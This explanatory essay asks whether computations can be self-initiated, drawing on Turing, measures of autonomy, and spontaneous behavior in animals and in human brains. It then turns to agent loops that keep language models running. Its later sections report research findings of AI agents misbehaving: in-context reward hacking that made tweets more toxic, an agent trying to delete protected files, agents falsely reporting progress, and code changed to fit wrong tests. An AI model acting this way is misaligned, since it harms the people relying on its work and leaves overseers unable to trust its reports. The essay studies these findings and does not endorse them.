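Scores on single responses are still useful, because a model that misreads amounts will do harm in any harness. But small error rates add up over a long sequence. If each response independently has a 0.1% chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one in 1,000 responses is about 63%. Failures can also be hard to reproduce when the same inputs don't always produce the same outputs, which Berry said can make debugging "a nightmare". To learn whether the invoice assistant pays any invoice twice, the firm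 has to test the model, harness, stored list and triggers together, on sequences that include repeated invoices, overlapping runs and crashes.

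## Is any computation truly self-initiated?

The invoice assistant that wakes itself on Wednesday afternoon to catch a discount seems to have started its own run, but a skeptic can reply that a clock started it. A quartz crystal in the computer vibrates at a steady rate, and a circuit counts the vibrations and interrupts the processor at regular intervals. The operating system's scheduler, a program that decides what runs next, then checks whether any job is due. On Wednesday afternoon it starts the harness, which calls the model. Somebody also had to install the software and switch the computer on.

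The skeptic's full argument is this:

1. Every computation has an earlier physical cause.
2. In a computer, the causes lead back through a clock and a scheduler to a person who switched the machine on.
3. A system starts itself only if nothing outside it caused the start.
4. Therefore no machine starts itself, and the distinction between systems that start themselves and systems that run only when called is empty.

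The requirement that nothing outside caused the start is easy to leave unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

### Lovelace's engine and Turing's replies

An older version of the objection comes from Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. She was concerned more with whether it could originate ideas than with when it could act. It could follow a mathematical analysis but could not anticipate "any analytical relations or truths". She also wrote that it could change its processes whenever a specified contingency occurred, so she accepted that it could respond to events without a new order, as long as somebody had specified the events beforehand.

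In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing agreed that Lovelace had no evidence of machines that originate anything, but denied that this showed they couldn't. With enough storage and speed, the Analytical Engine could have imitated any other digital machine, including any that did originate things. He answered the complaint that machines never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain his own original work didn't grow from "the seed planted in him by teaching". He added that machines often surprised him because he hadn't worked out what his instructions would lead to. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tended to assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences.

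In a 1951 radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said that a machine can only do what people order it to do, but that people needn't know what their orders will lead to, just as a gardener needn't understand germination. If a program did something interesting that its programmer had not anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated something.

Originating an idea is different from starting a run. A program that prints a surprising proof when someone presses a key has originated something in Turing's sense, but it didn't start itself. A metronome produces each tick without a request, but it doesn't originate anything. Turing's point about orders still applies to timing. The owner who told the assistant to pay invoices and look out for discounts didn't know this would lead to a run on Wednesday.

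Turing also gave an image that closely fits call-only systems. He wrote that someone might "inject" an idea into a machine, which would respond and then "drop into quiescence", like a piano string struck by a hammer. He contrasted this with an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor, in which one neutron from outside can set off others. If each event in the pile causes m further events on average, and m is below 1, one neutron leads to an expected total of 1 / (1 − m) events, counting the neutron itself. That total is 2 when m is 0.5 and 10 when m is 0.9. If m is above 1, the expected total has no limit. Turing wondered whether a machine could be "supercritical" in this way, so that one idea would give rise to a whole theory.

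Turing admitted that these comparisons were "recitations tending to produce belief" and not convincing arguments. But the arithmetic does count against the skeptic. If each event in the pile causes an average of 0.9 more (m = 0.9), nine of the ten expected events have their immediate cause inside the pile, even though a neutron from outside began the chain. So we can't infer from an outside start how much of the later activity comes from within.

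### The clerk has causes too

The clerk's request at 10:15 also has earlier physical causes. An invoice was on the desk, the owner had asked the clerk to clear the pile before lunch, and years earlier somebody had taught the clerk to read. Other causes go back to before the clerk was born. If having outside causes means that the assistant never starts anything, then the clerk never does either, and no computation is "human-initiated" or "self-initiated". A skeptic who wants to keep the first term and drop the second has to explain why outside causes rule out a start by the assistant but not one by the clerk.

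Free will is one candidate for what makes a computation truly self-initiated. In his radio talk, Turing saw two ways to reconcile free will with machines that behave like brains. Either the feeling of free will is an illusion, or people have free will but nobody can tell from their behavior. In both cases, free will can't be used to classify systems by what they do.

Another response is to look for computations that start without an earlier cause. Turing suggested that a machine could depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. On the usual interpretation of quantum physics, nothing earlier determines when a radium atom decays, so a computer that began a run at each decay would be an exception to the premise that every computation has an earlier cause. But hardly anyone would say that this computer decides when to run, so a lack of earlier causes is evidently not what people mean by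 starting oneself.

Responsibility is a better reason to treat human starts as special. A firm can ask the clerk to justify a payment and discipline the clerk for a bad one. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) raises the question of whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. If the designer always remains responsible, there is good reason to trace every run back to a person. But runs can have the same person responsible for them and still differ in how they started, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite whether or not they ordered the attack.

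The skeptic's appeal to the person who switched the machine on also explains too little. Suppose someone turned on the firm's server in January and the assistant completed 400 runs by December. All 400 depended on that one act, so it can't explain why a particular run came on Wednesday rather than Thursday. The explanation has to include the supplier's discount and the output of an earlier run. The skeptic is right that "self-initiated" cannot mean "uncaused", and that every machine's activity can be traced back to people. The remaining question is whether the causes that made the difference were inside the system or outside it.

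### Changing state without a stimulus

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders define autonomy in a way that allows for outside causes. They require an agent to be interactive, meaning that it and its surroundings can act on each other; autonomous, which they define as the "ability to change state without stimulus"; and adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which it changes state. An observer judges all three properties at a "level of abstraction", a chosen set of features to observe.

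At a given level, a change of state is external if it takes an input or yields an output, and internal otherwise. A system is autonomous at that level if it has internal changes. The same change can be internal at one level and external at another. For example, if an observer records a car's speed but not the position of the accelerator pedal, the car seems to speed up by itself.

Floridi returned to the account in *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, which uses a hospital thermostat as an example. An observer who can see the room's temperature, the patients' data and the heater sees a device that responds to inputs, so the thermostat is interactive but not autonomous. It is autonomous, however, at the level of an observer who sees only that it changes color and not the changes in the room that cause this.

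The skeptic describes the computer in enough detail to include the clock crystal, the scheduler and the person who switches it on. At that level, almost nothing the computer does counts as started from within. Describing it this way is legitimate, but a clerk described nerve by nerve wouldn't count as starting anything either.

A system might count as autonomous only because the observer lacks information. If the firm hid the timer settings from the clerk, the assistant's morning runs would look spontaneous to the clerk. Floridi denied that all levels are equally good, because people can compare them by how informative they are and how well they fit the data. A reasonable minimum for deciding who started a run is that the observer must see everything that enters the system from outside. By that standard, the color-changing thermostat is no longer autonomous, but a metronome still is, because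 it changes state without a stimulus. The metronome isn't an agent on this account, though, because it neither interacts nor adapts.

### Autonomy in bits

Bertschinger and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, proposed a way to put a number on autonomy. They called the proposal tentative. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit before the toss, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Writing H for entropy and a vertical bar for "given", their measure for a single step is

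autonomy = H(next state | surroundings) − H(next state | surroundings, own last state)

The first term is the uncertainty about what the system will do next for someone who knows only its surroundings. It is high when the surroundings don't dictate the system's behavior, which *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) calls "non-heteronomy". The second term is the uncertainty that remains for someone who also knows the system's last state. Subtracting it removes pure chance. The result is the number of bits by which the system's own past improves a prediction of its next state.

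Imagine several small devices, each with a light that is on or off. Once a second, someone outside flips a fair coin and sends the result to the device.

| Device | What the light does next | Uncertainty given the coin | Uncertainty given the coin and the light's last state | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | Copies the outside coin | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Coin-flipper | Follows another fair coin, flipped inside | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
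| Metronome | Alternates, after a random first state | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Push-button lamp | Switches on heads, stays as it is on tails | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Stuck lamp | Stays forever in a random first state | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |

The echo scores 0 because the outside coin fully predicts it. The coin-flipper also scores 0 because neither the outside coin nor its own past helps predict it, so all of its uncertainty is noise. The metronome scores 1 because its last state fully determines its next one, regardless of the outside coin. If it randomly failed to switch 10% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain and its score would fall to 0.53.

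The measure thus separates self-driven behavior from both reaction and noise, which the skeptic's argument cannot do. But a clock gets the top score. The push-button lamp also scores 1 bit, although it is a very clear example of a call-only device, changing only when someone outside pushes the button. It scores well because the effect of each push depends on whether the lamp was already on. The stuck lamp gets the same score even though it does nothing. In a 2009 research summary, Bertschinger reported a close relationship between autonomy and memory, and the lamps' scores suggest that memory is much of what the measure detects.

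The metronome's score also depends on its random first state. If everyone knew its light was on at exactly noon, anyone with a watch could predict the light without looking, and the score would be 0. A job that runs at 2:00 every night scores 0 for the same reason if the time of day counts as part of its surroundings.

An agent that affects its environment poses a further problem. In the working-paper version, Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues explained that their measure works well when a system cannot influence its environment. When a system fully controls its environment, they recommended ignoring the environment and measuring only how well the system's last state predicts its next one. The invoice assistant falls between these cases. If its timer counts as part of the environment, the alarm perfectly predicts the Wednesday run, so the measure attributes none of the run to the assistant,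 even though the assistant set the alarm.

Moving the timer inside the boundary solves this, but the measure gives little help in deciding where to draw the boundary. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) proves that enlarging a system can never lower its score. For example, the echo and the coin that drives it score 1 bit when treated as one system, because the coin that predicts the light is now inside. The paper suggests enlarging a system until additions no longer improve the prediction of its future. That may find an organism in biological data, but a firm that wants to know who started a payment usually has a boundary in mind already, such as the software it can switch off.

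The neuroscientist Anil Seth built a similar measure from statistics that economists use. *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling* (Seth, 2007) proposes predicting a system's next value from the past of outside variables, and then again with the system's own past added. The more its own past improves the prediction, the more "G-autonomy" the system has (the G is for Clive Granger, who devised the underlying test). The score is the natural logarithm of the first prediction's error variance divided by the second's. If the variance falls from 4 to 1, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39, and if it doesn't fall, the score is 0. *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (Seth, 2010) applied the measure to a simulation of predators and prey and found that evolutionary adaptation increased autonomy. This measure also gives clocks high scores, because a metronome's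 past predicts its future well.

Both measures normally use recorded behavior, so their scores depend on what happened to occur during the recording. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compares them with causal versions, in which an experimenter sets a system's state and watches the effect. An engineer could test the invoice assistant similarly by changing the discount date in its stored notes and checking whether the alarm time changes.

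### Who chose the time, and who chose the purpose?

That last experiment tests for something that a clock lacks. The assistant's alarm should move because a different date makes a different time better for the firm. A usable definition of a self-initiated run can therefore combine the boundary with a test for choices of this kind:

1. State the boundary, listing what counts as part of the system.
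2. Ask who chose the time. The system did if it could have run at other times and selected this one because it suited some purpose.
3. Ask who chose the purpose. The system did if no person's request or standing instruction called for the work.

A machine-initiated run is self-initiated if the system chose when to run, what the run was for, or both. Choosing here means only that the system compared alternatives and the result depended on the comparison. It doesn't require consciousness or freedom from earlier causes.

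| System | Boundary | Who or what set the time | Who chose the purpose | Self-initiated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The device on the wall | The householder's setting and the room's temperature | The householder | No |
| Nightly backup | The computer, including its clock | The administrator | The administrator | No |
| Random timer for spot checks | The program and its random number generator | Chance | The auditor | No |
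| Invoice assistant with its own wake-up | Model, harness and timer | The assistant | The owner | Yes, in its timing |

The thermostat comes close to passing the test. Its timing serves a purpose, and it turns the heat on sooner in colder weather. But it doesn't compare alternatives, because the householder's setting and the temperature together determine when it acts. A more elaborate thermostat might learn how long the house takes to warm up and calculate that it should start at 5:20 to reach the right temperature by 7:00. That begins to look like choosing a time, so the test has borderline cases. If the system included the whole house, the drop in temperature would be an internal event, but the ordinary thermostat still wouldn't have chosen when to respond to it.

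The nightly backup, like the metronome, starts from inside its boundary, and Floridi and Sanders would count it as autonomous at a level of abstraction where the clock is internal. It isn't self-initiated, because the administrator chose the 2:00 start. The randomly timed checks aren't self-initiated either. The auditor leaves their timing to chance so that nobody can predict it, and the program doesn't choose when to run them. This would still be true if the timer used radium decay instead of ordinary random numbers.

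The invoice assistant chose to run on Wednesday because the discount expires on Thursday, and it would have chosen another day if the deadline had been different. Some commercial assistants already schedule themselves this way. As with Lynch and Tuttle's automata, whether the computation is self-initiated depends on what we count as part of the system. The answer would be "no" if we counted only the model during a single call.

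Purpose is harder to assign, because a broad instruction leaves the system to supply more of the purpose than a narrow one does. Suppose the assistant notices that a supplier has raised its prices and schedules a run to ask other suppliers for quotes. If the owner told it only to pay matching invoices, the assistant chose that purpose itself. If the owner told it to keep costs down, the owner set the general purpose and the assistant chose the specific one.

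The skeptic can still say, correctly, that the developer's training gave the model whatever habits led it to choose Wednesday. Teachers and employers gave the clerk similar habits. But the developer had never heard of the supplier or its discount, and could not have predicted which day the assistant would run.

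## What does spontaneous behavior in animals show about machines?

A cat that gets up and crosses a room seems to start itself more fully than an invoice assistant with a timer. The physiologist Charles Sherrington thought that movement begins as a reflex, which is a response to a stimulus, and that walking is a chain of reflexes, each set off by sensations from the previous movement. Calabrese and Marder (2026), in *Blue plaque review series*, describe how Thomas Graham Brown, a researcher in Sherrington's laboratory, produced strong evidence against this account in 1911.

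Graham Brown cut the nerve roots that carry sensation from a cat's hindlimbs to its spinal cord, and disabled all the hindlimb muscles except the pair he was recording. When he then cut the spinal cord some distance away, the two muscles began contracting alternately, as they do in stepping. Sensation from the legs could not have driven this rhythm, so he concluded that the spinal cord generates it and that sensation only adjusts the steps to the ground. Most physiologists ignored the result until the 1960s, after Donald Wilson found that a locust with no sensation from its wings still beat them in rhythm, though more slowly, as long as wind blew on its head.

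The cut and the wind, which set off the rhythms in the two experiments, both came from outside the circuit. The experiments therefore show that one stimulus can start a long activity that needs no further stimuli, but not that an animal can start walking without one. The biologist T. H. Huxley had compared this kind of prolonged response to a musical box, in which striking one key produces a whole tune. Later work on crayfish went further, showing that a nerve cord removed from the animal could spontaneously produce the rhythm of the small limbs under its abdomen.

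A run of the invoice assistant is closer to Sherrington's chain than to Huxley's musical box, because it would stall if the harness stopped returning results to the model. Cats may use both methods. *Operation regimes of spinal circuits controlling locomotion* reports simulations in which an intact cat needs sensory feedback to walk slowly, but from about 0.4 meters per second its spinal circuits can generate the rhythm without it.

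In the 1930s the psychologist B. F. Skinner made a different distinction, between elicited and emitted behavior. Food in the mouth elicits saliva. A rat's first press on a lever is emitted, because an observer can find no particular stimulus that produces it. Skinner still thought emitted behavior had causes, and he explained how often it occurs by its past consequences, such as food that followed earlier presses. But failing to find a stimulus is a weak standard, since the observer may have missed one. Testing whether animals act unprompted requires surroundings in which nothing changes.

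### Flies, leeches and crayfish

In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) glued each fruit fly to a small hook, attached the hook to a meter that measured the fly's attempts to turn, and let it fly in place for 30 minutes inside a blank white drum. Nothing the fly did changed what it saw. The 13 flies in this group still made sudden turns throughout. The analysis excluded any fly with fewer than 300 turns, so those included averaged at least one every six seconds.

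The researchers then asked whether the timing of the turns was just noise. If a turn were equally likely at every moment, long gaps between turns would be rarer than they were in the flies. A process whose rate drifts at random does produce long gaps, but their order carries no information. Shuffling the flies' gaps destroyed a pattern in the data, so when a fly turned depended partly on when it had turned before. More elaborate combinations of random processes also failed to match the data, and nonlinear models forecast the flies' turning force better than linear ones did. Maye and colleagues inferred that the fly's brain contains an "initiator", which follows largely deterministic rules but is so sensitive to tiny differences that its output is unpredictable.

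These tests rule out several kinds of noise, but not every kind. The flies also had plenty of input. They were in bright light and stuck to a hook, and Maye and colleagues assumed they were trying to escape. But being held was constant, so it cannot explain why a fly turned at one moment rather than three seconds later, even if the whole half hour was one long response to being held.

Flies respond much more when they have something to look at. In *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila*, Censi, Straw and colleagues (2013) found that a single feature of what freely flying flies saw could explain 93% of their decisions about turning. The two results are compatible, because flies can turn with no change in their surroundings even if most of their turns in ordinary flight may be responses.

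Briggman and colleagues (2005) repeatedly gave isolated leech nervous systems an identical electrical stimulus, which sometimes produced the nerve activity for swimming and sometimes that for crawling. Stray sensations are unlikely to explain this variation, because no body was attached. The researchers also found a neuron that influenced the choice. Making its voltage more negative during the stimulus favored swimming, and more positive favored crawling. Still, each choice followed a stimulus that the experimenters had applied, so the nervous system determined the type of behavior but not its timing.

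The crayfish experiments bear more directly on how behavior starts. Kagaya and Takahata (2010), in *Readiness Discharge for Spontaneous Initiation of Walking in Crayfish*, recorded from brain neurons while the animals walked, sometimes unprompted and sometimes in response to a touch. Certain neurons became active more than a second before unprompted walking, whichever direction the crayfish went. When a touch started the walk, those neurons were inactive and others were active instead. Unprompted walking therefore isn't just a response to a stimulus too faint for the experimenters to notice, or at least it uses a different pathway from a response to touch. They also found three units that stopped walking and one that could cancel the effect of the early activity.

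### The readiness potential

Human brains show a similar build-up. In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage at the scalp that begins a second or more before a person moves without a cue. Benjamin Libet later asked people to watch a fast-moving clock hand, move whenever they felt like it, and report where the clock hand had been when they first felt the urge to move. The readiness potential began at least 300 milliseconds before the reported urge. Many people concluded that the brain decides to move before the person is aware of deciding.

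Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offered another explanation. In their model, a signal in the brain changes a little at each time step, and the person moves when it reaches a threshold:

change in signal = push − leak × signal + noise

The push is constant and represents the general demand to move at some point. The leak pulls the signal back down. Suppose the push is 0.1 and the leak is 0.5. Without noise, the signal levels off at 0.2, where the leak (0.5 × 0.2) cancels the push. If the threshold is 0.3, only random fluctuations can carry the signal over it.

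This model can produce a readiness potential without any specific preparation. Researchers obtain the potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging them. According to the model, the signal in each recording has just climbed to the threshold when the movement occurs, so the average must rise toward the end. Similar climbs that fell back before reaching the threshold are left out of the average because no movement followed them.

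Schurger and colleagues tested the model on 16 people. They chose its settings to match how long people waited before moving, then used the same settings to predict the shape of the readiness potential. The prediction accounted for 96% of the variation in the average curve. In a second experiment, they told people to press a button immediately if they heard a click, which came at unpredictable times. In the fastest third of responses, the voltage had already shifted in the same direction as a readiness potential during the half second before the click. People could not have been preparing for a click they couldn't predict, but their signal might have been near the threshold by chance.

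If this is right, the decision is the crossing of the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement, and not the early part of the potential. Participants reported feeling the urge at about the same time, so Libet's gap between deciding and noticing would largely disappear. Schurger and colleagues accepted that they had shown only that the potential could arise this way, not that it does.

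Their critics dispute how much the noise contributes to the signal's rise. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, pointed out that nobody has measured the supposed fluctuations directly. They also ran the model 10,000 times with its published settings. By the time the signal crossed the threshold, the push had contributed 0.7 units on average and the noise had contributed none, because its ups and downs canceled out across trials. The noise still explains why some waits are longer than others. But Bogler and colleagues showed that a model with no noise during the wait can also produce a readiness potential. In this model, the starting level and speed are set at random at the beginning, and the signal then climbs steadily. The model also predicts the result with the clicks. Because it fixes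 the time of the movement from the outset, an early decision remains possible.

There is also evidence that the brain actually prepares for self-initiated actions. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) found that brain activity became more uniform across trials before people acted at a time of their choosing than before they acted on instruction. Drifting noise alone would not obviously produce this difference.

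Neuroscientists call these movements "self-initiated" because no cue sets them off. The invoice assistant met a stricter standard when it chose Wednesday. It had a reason for its timing, whereas Libet asked participants not to have one. The experimenter also provided the purpose by asking them to move. If Schurger and colleagues are right, noise determined the exact moment, much as a random timer might schedule an auditor's spot check. Everyday actions usually combine reasons and chance. Someone who puts a cup of coffee within reach has a reason to drink it in the next few minutes, but chance may determine the exact second.

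### Is variability the same as initiative?

The neurobiologist Björn Brembs, one of the researchers on the fly study, thinks such experiments should change how we see brains in general. In *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (2010), he argues that behavior is variable by default, even in flies and snails, and that animals learn to be predictable when it benefits them. He and the geneticist Martin Heisenberg see brains as primarily active and only secondarily responsive, and he credits Heisenberg with recognizing early that active processes in a fly's brain give the fly a basic kind of freedom.

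Brembs's main argument is evolutionary. Reliable responses are efficient, but other animals can exploit them. The tentacled snake startles a fish with one part of its body so that the fish's escape reflex carries it into the snake's mouth. A cockroach is harder to catch this way because it flees from a puff of air at a different angle each time. Variable behavior also lets an animal discover what its actions do. In one experiment, a heat beam switches on whenever a tethered fly tries to turn left. No stimulus signals beforehand that turning matters, so the fly has to turn first and then learn from the result. Flies do learn to make fewer left turns.

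An obvious objection is that variation isn't the same as initiative, since coin tosses vary too. Brembs accepts that randomness isn't enough, and notes that nobody would hold a person responsible for harm done by convulsions during a seizure. He answers with a two-stage process that goes back to William James, in which the brain first generates options, partly by chance, and then selects among them according to the animal's needs and motives.

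The evidence for the two stages is uneven. The blank drum experiment provides evidence about how the fly generates turns but almost none about how it selects them, because no turn was better for the fly than any other. The heat experiment is better evidence of initiative, since the fly tries something unprompted and keeps or drops it depending on the consequences. But even there, the fly may only be adjusting a habit, not comparing possible futures.

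### Which parallels with machines hold?

Ongoing activity is the clearest difference between a brain and a language model. A human brain uses most of its energy on processing that no particular stimulus triggers, whereas a model computes nothing between calls. Adding a timer and a harness reduces this difference only slightly. The assistant as a whole then has its own rhythm, like the spinal cord in Graham Brown's experiments, but it has no fluctuating activity between ticks that might produce a new action.

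An engineer could add spontaneous behavior to an assistant with a few lines of code. The code would keep a number that rises with the number of unpaid invoices, decays over time, fluctuates at random and triggers a run when it crosses a threshold. If Schurger and colleagues are right, this would copy the last step before an uncued human movement fairly well. Few people would think it made the assistant much more like a person. The mechanism that starts an action can be very simple, and most of what interests us about human initiative is in the reasons that feed into that mechanism.

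Random sampling lets a language model give different answers to the same text, much as the leech's nervous system gives different responses to the same stimulus. The parallel fails for the fly, whose internal variability affects when it turns, because sampling happens only within a call and cannot start one. Machines can also vary their behavior without randomness. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* describes robots that do this under a deterministic rule that depends only on their own internal workings.

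Needs are harder to compare. Brembs emphasizes that living things constantly take in energy and act partly to maintain that supply. Luck and d'Inverno's factory robot, which stops fitting tires to recharge, has something that works like hunger. But a robot with a flat battery can recover fully once someone plugs it in, unlike a starved animal. The invoice assistant lacks even this need, because its electricity doesn't depend on whether it pays the suppliers.

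This also means that the assistant is no worse off after sitting idle for a month. An animal that did nothing until prompted would miss food and mates, so evolution favored animals that act without prompting. Developers have mostly selected language models for how well they respond to requests. When the assistant is idle, the firm loses its discounts, which gives it a reason to install a timer and could give developers a reason to train models to look for work. In either case the pressure to act would come from what people want done, whereas a hungry crayfish starts walking to meet its own need for food.

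## How does a model that only answers come to run on its own?

A firm can use the same kind of model to keep its assistant working between requests. It can feed the model's output back in as part of the next input, so that each answer leads to another call. Software built around language models does this at up to three levels.

### Three loops, one inside another

The innermost loop produces a single answer, adding one word or word fragment per pass, so an answer of 400 fragments takes 400 passes. The person who asked the question directly starts only the first pass. Still, hardly anyone would say the model is running on its own, because the loop soon ends and changes nothing outside the computer.

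The second is the *agent loop*. A harness keeps calling the model with its earlier output and new observations until a stopping condition holds. A minimal version looks like this:

```
history = [request]                      # PERSON types the request
repeat up to 500 times:
    if stop_pressed(): stop              # PERSON may interrupt
    output = model(history)              # one call
    add output to history
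    if output has no tool request: stop  # the model declares the work done
    result = carry_out(output)           # the harness opens a file, pays a bill
    add result to history
    if tests_pass(): stop
```

One line of this program calls the model, and ordinary code does the rest. The history is the stored state and each call is one step, and together they turn a transformational program into a reactive system. A person is involved only at the two lines marked PERSON, though somebody also chose the limit of 500 and wrote the tests before the run began.

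Many coding tools involve a person at a third point by asking for approval before any consequential action. The software engineer Addy Osmani warns of "approval fatigue", in which every request starts to feel the same. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026) adds that OpenAI's coding tool Codex can pass some approvals to a separate reviewing agent, which removes the person from those decisions.

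When the agent loop ends, an outer loop restarts it. The outer loop might give the agent the same instruction every time, such as "read the notes file, do the next task on the list, and update the notes". Each new run begins with an empty history and continues the work from the files the last run left. After the first start, the loop can run without a person. If the software waits for a scheduled time or an email between runs, it is an always-on agent. Such an agent still uses "the same core loop as other agents", according to Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026).

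### From AutoGPT to goal commands

In 2023, Toran Bruce Richards's AutoGPT and Yohei Nakajima's BabyAGI made agent loops widely known. A BabyAGI user typed one objective. The program called a model once to do the first task on a list, again to propose new tasks based on the result, and a third time to put the list in order. AutoGPT asked its user to approve each action unless the user had switched on a "continuous" mode. Both programs were loops written around existing models that other people were using to answer questions.

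By 2026 such loops had become standard features of coding tools. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes two common forms. One repeats a prompt at fixed intervals. In the other, the user defines a completion condition, and a second, smaller model judges after every turn whether the work meets it. Osmani lists the commands /loop and /goal in Anthropic's Claude Code, and a Goal mode in Codex that cycles through planning, acting, testing and reviewing. A user might ask an agent to make a web page usable in under a second, then leave it to try one change after another.

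A single request can therefore start hours of work. This was already possible in February 2025, when models ran a simulated vending machine business in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). Most runs took 5 to 10 hours, and no one had to say anything after the initial instructions.

### When does a loop stop?

An agent loop usually stops when the model declares the work done, a budget of time, money or cycles runs out, a test passes, or a person interrupts. How long a run lasts depends heavily on how likely these events are in any one cycle.

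If every cycle has the same chance q of being the last, the average number of cycles is 1/q. This is the formula for Turing's atomic pile, with m replaced by 1 − q, the chance that a cycle leads to another.

| Chance of stopping in each cycle | Average length | Half of runs have ended by | Still running after 200 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 cycles | Cycle 35 | 1.8% |
| 0.2% | 500 cycles | Cycle 347 | 67% |

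One of these loops continues after 98% of cycles and the other after 99.8%, a difference that would be hard to notice in a single cycle. But if a cycle takes two minutes, the first loop runs for an average of an hour and 40 minutes and the second for almost 17 hours. Developers can therefore make runs much longer without giving a model any new goal of continuing, just by removing most of the crashes, mistakes and needless questions that used to end runs early.

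A budget matters most for a loop that seldom stops by itself. A budget of 100 cycles reduces the average length of a loop that would otherwise average 50 cycles to 43, and reduces the average for a loop that would otherwise run 500 cycles to 91.

In real loops, the chance of stopping varies. A model that is making progress becomes more likely to stop as it nears the end of the task, but one that is stuck may never stop. In its worst *Vending-Bench* run, OpenAI's o3-mini began writing the names of its tools as ordinary text, which the harness couldn't carry out. It kept doing this for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended.

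The simplest stopping condition is the model's own statement that it has finished, but it is often a poor one. Park and Choi had an agent edit a website to increase sign-ups, and measured the result with simulated visitors whose behavior the agent couldn't see and could influence only by changing the site. The agent reported an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups had stayed the same or fallen in 56% of them. A stronger model that read the changes critically did better, but 44% of the changes it accepted had made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

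On a second task, where the files showed whether the work was right, the same judge accepted no false progress. So the earlier errors came mostly from limits on what the judge could see. This was a small pilot with a simulated public, and the exact percentages would probably differ elsewhere. Still, the invoice assistant has the same problem if it reports paying a supplier and nobody checks with the bank.

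Osmani therefore recommends a stopping condition that software can measure, evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own account, and a limit on time, attempts and spending. However, an agent can pass a test without doing what the test's author wanted. Park and Choi report that *SpecBench* (2026), a study of coding agents, compared scores on tests the agents could see with scores on hidden tests. The gap grew steeply with the length of the task.

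### Feedback that pushes toward a score

Even a harmless request can lead to worse behavior when a loop keeps improving on the last answer. Pan and colleagues (2024) called this "in-context reward hacking", in which later outputs serve the stated goal better than the first but are less safe, though nobody has retrained the model. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts the experiments by Pan and colleagues. GPT-4 rewrote tweets to attract more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. A GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to complete more of its task.

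The request for engagement doesn't mention politeness, so nothing in the feedback favors politeness. If slightly ruder tweets attract slightly more replies, each round starts from a ruder tweet than the last. A single call would have produced only one tweet.

Wan and colleagues repeated the tweet experiment on four models. Toxicity tended to rise in 55% of runs with GPT-3.5, 69% with Qwen2.5, 76% with GPT-4 and 85% with Llama 3.1. About half of runs would show a rise by chance, so the effect is clear for the last three and slight for GPT-3.5. In tasks with simulated tools, the rate of unsafe behavior was between 22% and 33%. When GPT-4 was made to list safety constraints first and then search for good answers within them, its rate of rising toxicity fell from 76% to 37%. That suggests the problem arose partly because the original request specified so little.

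All four models were old by 2026, but newer ones had the same problem. *COBALT* (2026) gave them feedback from incorrect tests while they wrote code over several rounds. Even the latest models often changed their code to fit the wrong tests, when they should have kept any program that was already correct.

### Loops without a task

A loop usually moves in a consistent direction even without a score to guide it. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4, a report on tests of the new models, describes 200 open-ended conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, each 30 turns long. In 90–100% of them, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence, then moved on to profuse thanks and spiritual or poetic language. By the end, most had reached themes such as cosmic unity, and many had dwindled to emoji or near-empty messages. One transcript contains 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic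 called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor and had not trained the model to produce it.

When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically hadn't reached the spiritual stage. That stage, the strangest part of the result, thus appeared mainly when the harness kept the conversation going after the models would have stopped.

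In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) discuss one proposed explanation, that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's tendencies. A tendency that grew 10% every turn would roughly double in seven turns and grow more than 17-fold in 30. Ko and Geiping had models debate copies of themselves on 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and found that each model drifted toward its own characteristic way of ending. Their main score for how far apart these endings are is weak evidence, because the formula always gives more than 1, the threshold they used. But selected debates that they reran with different random seeds ended in similar places, and so did debates without assigned sides.

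Later models don't all end up in the same state. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports on five 60-message conversations for each of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba settled into spiritual bliss within the first half. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't. Anthropic repeated its own test on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to *Section 7*, part of an online summary of the results, uncertainty was the most common subject, at 50%, and 55% of the conversations ended in "coherent meta-loops" instead of emoji or bliss.

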